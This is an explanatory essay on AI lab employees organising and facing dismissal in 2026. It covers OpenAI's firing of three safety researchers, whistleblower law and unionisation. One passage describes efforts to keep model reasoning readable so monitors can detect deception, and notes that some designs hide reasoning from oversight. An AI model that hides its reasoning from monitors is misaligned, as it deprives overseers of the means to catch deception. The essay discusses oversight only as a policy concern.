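Giving way would have been expensive for Google. Before it bid for the contract, one of its lawyers warned that winning would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", with almost no ability to sue over permitted uses. To meet the protesters' demand, Google would therefore have had to break with a government customer, whereas it let the Maven contract run out.

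The dismissals did not end opposition to Nimbus. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, says she first learned of the contract when Google fired the American protesters. London had no internal movement at the time and she did not know what else to do, so she bought a Palestine hoodie and wore it to the office. She later helped organise staff there. This is only one case, but it shows that a public dismissal can inform the people it is meant to deter.

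### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff for mishandling sensitive information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The dismissed staff were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of the inquiry. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatures from OpenAI on that petition.

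Balesni and Korbak had also been campaigning to keep models' reasoning readable. Many advanced models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can search those steps for signs of deception. Some new designs would do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Balesni wanted the companies to agree not to build such models.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, whom METR had contracted to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. They asked three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous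 meetings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

The table draws on that article and on KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle information? | They never shared confidential information outside the company | They broke clear policies more than once, and not only in work with outside evaluators |
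| Were their outside contacts allowed? | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals |
| What about the executive's email that Wang opened? | She had asked IT to remove her access, opened the message by accident and reported it at once | The access itself was not the problem |
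| Why were they dismissed? | For safety advocacy or work with outsiders, on a pretext | For a breach of trust, and not for raising concerns |

Neither side disputes that the three researchers OpenAI fired had openly raised safety concerns, or that the company has not told the public what information they mishandled. The researchers say they received no written explanation either. In a 9 October statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI claimed the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published".

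This evidence does not settle who is right. Astral Codex Ten judged in November that the accusations "seem to be false", which is more than the published facts can support. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect the employees' privacy or the secret itself. It also has a reputational reason to stay vague. When it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, it told him why, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thinks that repeating the reason in public made the company look worse. It is also possible that the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less outspoken employees.

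The lack of explanation can frighten staff whichever account is true. If OpenAI had said that it dismissed people for using Signal with evaluators, other staff could have kept talking to evaluators through an approved channel. Without a stated reason, their safest course is to avoid evaluators altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. That fear would make any embedded evaluator less effective, because evaluators depend on staff being willing to explain what they know.

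An OpenAI research leader wrote in a staff memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. Agreeing was easy because Altman had already promised outside evaluation. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the work did not end. The fear of restriction was more accurate, because Mowshowitz judged that all four assessors got much less access than Altman had pledged. OpenAI does not appear to have published the general rules on outside contact that the researchers requested.

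On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked about a report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time. The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). No reply seems to be public.

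### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects concerted activity, in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not lawfully dismiss seven non-union machinists for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop.

The act excludes supervisors, managers who help set company policy, and independent contractors. A senior researcher who assigns work and uses her own judgement to direct a team may count as a supervisor. If so, the act does not protect many of the employees executives listen to most. These employees may also be the most worried. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

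Legal protection also depends on what the employees are asking for. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), workers at a paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed a state law on unions. The Supreme Court protected them because both issues affected their interests as employees, even though their employer controlled neither. It added that some causes are too remote from those interests to be protected.

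In an earlier case, usually called Jefferson Standard (1953), employees lost protection because of how they argued. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. An AI researcher who publicly calls her employer's model shoddy takes a similar risk unless she connects the criticism to a dispute about her work.

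These cases suggest how the law might treat some demands at an AI company, though courts do not seem to have ruled on a protest over catastrophic AI risk.

| Demand by a group of staff | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hire more safety testers, because the present team is overworked | Probably protected | Concerns staffing and workload |
| Write clear rules on talking to evaluators, so that nobody is dismissed for guessing wrong | Probably protected | Concerns discipline and job security |
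| Limit automation that would replace researchers | Arguable | Concerns jobs, but also a basic business decision |
| Delay a model that might help someone build a biological weapon | Probably unprotected | Concerns danger to the public |
| Cancel a military contract | Probably unprotected, unless tied to the employees' own duties | Concerns how a customer uses the product |

Astral Codex Ten considers the argument that human extinction would worsen working conditions at AI companies. The post rejects it, probably correctly, because a disaster that harms everyone is not specifically a workplace problem. Organisers can still pursue some of the same goals through the first two demands in the table. For example, a larger testing team might find the biological danger that staff could not safely have protested directly.

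Employees who win a case can usually get back their job and lost pay, minus what they earned elsewhere in the meantime. A researcher who finds an equally well-paid job within a week would receive very little, and the company would pay no fine, so a rich employer has only a weak reason to obey the law.

### Whistleblower rules and union recognition

Whistleblower law can protect a single employee who warns about danger to the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, much like the one the "Right to Warn" signatories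 had requested.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A product engineer who discovered such a risk might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly covers reports of lawbreaking. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The statute does not include journalists or independent evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, so it would not have clearly protected the conversations with METR and Greenblatt.

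The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is broader. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block, but the bill was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

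Their prospects may then improve, because Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies, though *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes disagreement over which committees should lead. Grassley is a Republican and his bill has supporters in both parties, so it does not depend entirely on the Democrats' win.

No law will make it easy to prove why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company attributed her departure to sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said it had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. A law can help by making the employer prove that it would have dismissed the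 person anyway, but a company that keeps good records of employees' minor rule-breaking may be able to prove that.

British employees can seek collective protection through union recognition. Some DeepMind staff in London have been organising to win it. A union first asks the employer to recognise it voluntarily. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition if the workers concerned support it, usually after a ballot. The employer must then negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. It would not have to negotiate over military contracts or model releases, but staff could raise these issues through the recognised union's officers, meetings and membership list.

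### Should AI staff organise?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in November that AI company employees should organise soon. He does not expect most of them to seek an officially recognised majority union, which would have stronger bargaining rights but less freedom to campaign on matters outside the workplace. A smaller group that relies on concerted activity could call itself a "research council" if employees found the word "union" too adversarial.

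He expects researchers' scarcity to protect such a group better than the law does. There is some evidence that researchers have influence. They helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states, according to Axios reporting relayed by 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026). A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "castrated" the company.

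The OpenAI dismissals show that being hard to replace gives researchers only limited protection. The company removed three prominent researchers together while the press was already following its safety failures closely. Alexander could fairly reply that three people without an organisation are easier to dismiss than 30 with one. No group of that size has tested his argument, and the first to do so would take a considerable risk.

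Alexander also argues that a staff organisation could make companies' promises more believable. Executives struggle to commit themselves because nobody inside the company can hold them to their word. A staff group could demand that evaluators receive employee-level access by a fixed date, and protest publicly if the company missed it. Even employees who trust their chief executive might welcome this, because they may not trust the next one. But executives could not simply create and fund such a group, because American law limits employers' ability to control or finance organisations that bargain with them on behalf of staff.

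Employees who own shares may be reluctant to hold their company to its safety commitments. If a researcher holds $5 million of stock and a three-month safety delay would reduce its value by 4 per cent, enforcing the delay would cost her $200,000. She might accept that loss to avoid a serious danger, but a colleague who doubts the danger would not. Selling shares can have the opposite effect, because an employee who has already sold enough to live on has less to fear from dismissal.

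Staff also disagree about what they want. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Wang guessed that 8 to 10 per cent of employees at the leading laboratories had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a much milder request than a strike. Unions at other technology organisations have started with far more support. Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing* reports that more than 80 of the Archive's 124 eligible workers signed up before asking for recognition, and that Wikimedia's staff voted for a union by 158 to 14. The Archive's workers were asking for better pay, benefits and career paths. If an AI union recruited widely on those issues, most of its members might oppose slowing down.

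The third argument is that staff groups at two rival companies might agree to refuse the same dangerous work, even when their employers could not agree to avoid it without legal risk. Alexander notes that American competition law treats agreements between unions more leniently than agreements between companies.

This is the weakest part of Alexander's case. The antitrust exemption for unions mainly protects workers who pursue their own interests as workers, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1945 that a union can lose it by joining with businesses to restrain trade. If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged their staff to make such a pact, a court could treat it as an agreement between the companies. Alexander acknowledges that his example may be on the border of legality. He would still welcome it, partly because the pact might no longer matter by the time a court case ended. That may be sound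 strategy for the cause, but the employees named in the lawsuit would face the legal consequences.

Alexander suggests that organisers begin with AI systems that could replace researchers, because that is plainly a labour matter and might attract colleagues who don't worry about extinction. But those systems would also weaken researchers' leverage, so a staff group should use its influence early to win commitments that will last after that influence fades, such as a contract that gives outside evaluators continuing access.

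### Staying or resigning in public

An employee who stays can object again, see whether the company keeps its promises and help colleagues who are less secure. She also keeps doing work she may think is dangerous, and she may grow more cautious as her unvested shares accumulate. Staying matters most where a company has few safety staff, because whoever replaced her might care less about safety.

People who resign publicly give up enough to be believed, but they can do it only once. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached Congress within days, which took more than luck. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, Coxon would have had to find an interested journalist first and time his announcement to match the article. An employee who quits on impulse and posts about it that evening would probably get much less attention.

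Whistleblowers face a different danger, which is that the company will identify them. Companies may check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked, on the theory that someone deciding whether to leak it will read it repeatedly. A person who complains internally and then takes the same complaint outside is also easy to identify. Astral Codex Ten recommends speaking first to Psst, from a personal device with no company software on it. Psst is a nonprofit that gives technology workers confidential legal advice.

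Staying to organise seems the better first choice for most people who still have some influence and a few allies, because they can still resign later, whereas people who resign can rarely return. Resignation makes more sense for someone whose manager has stopped listening or who has been told to do work she considers wrong. Before she goes, she loses little by joining colleagues in the same position to ask for one specific change that they could verify, and offering to stay if the company makes it.
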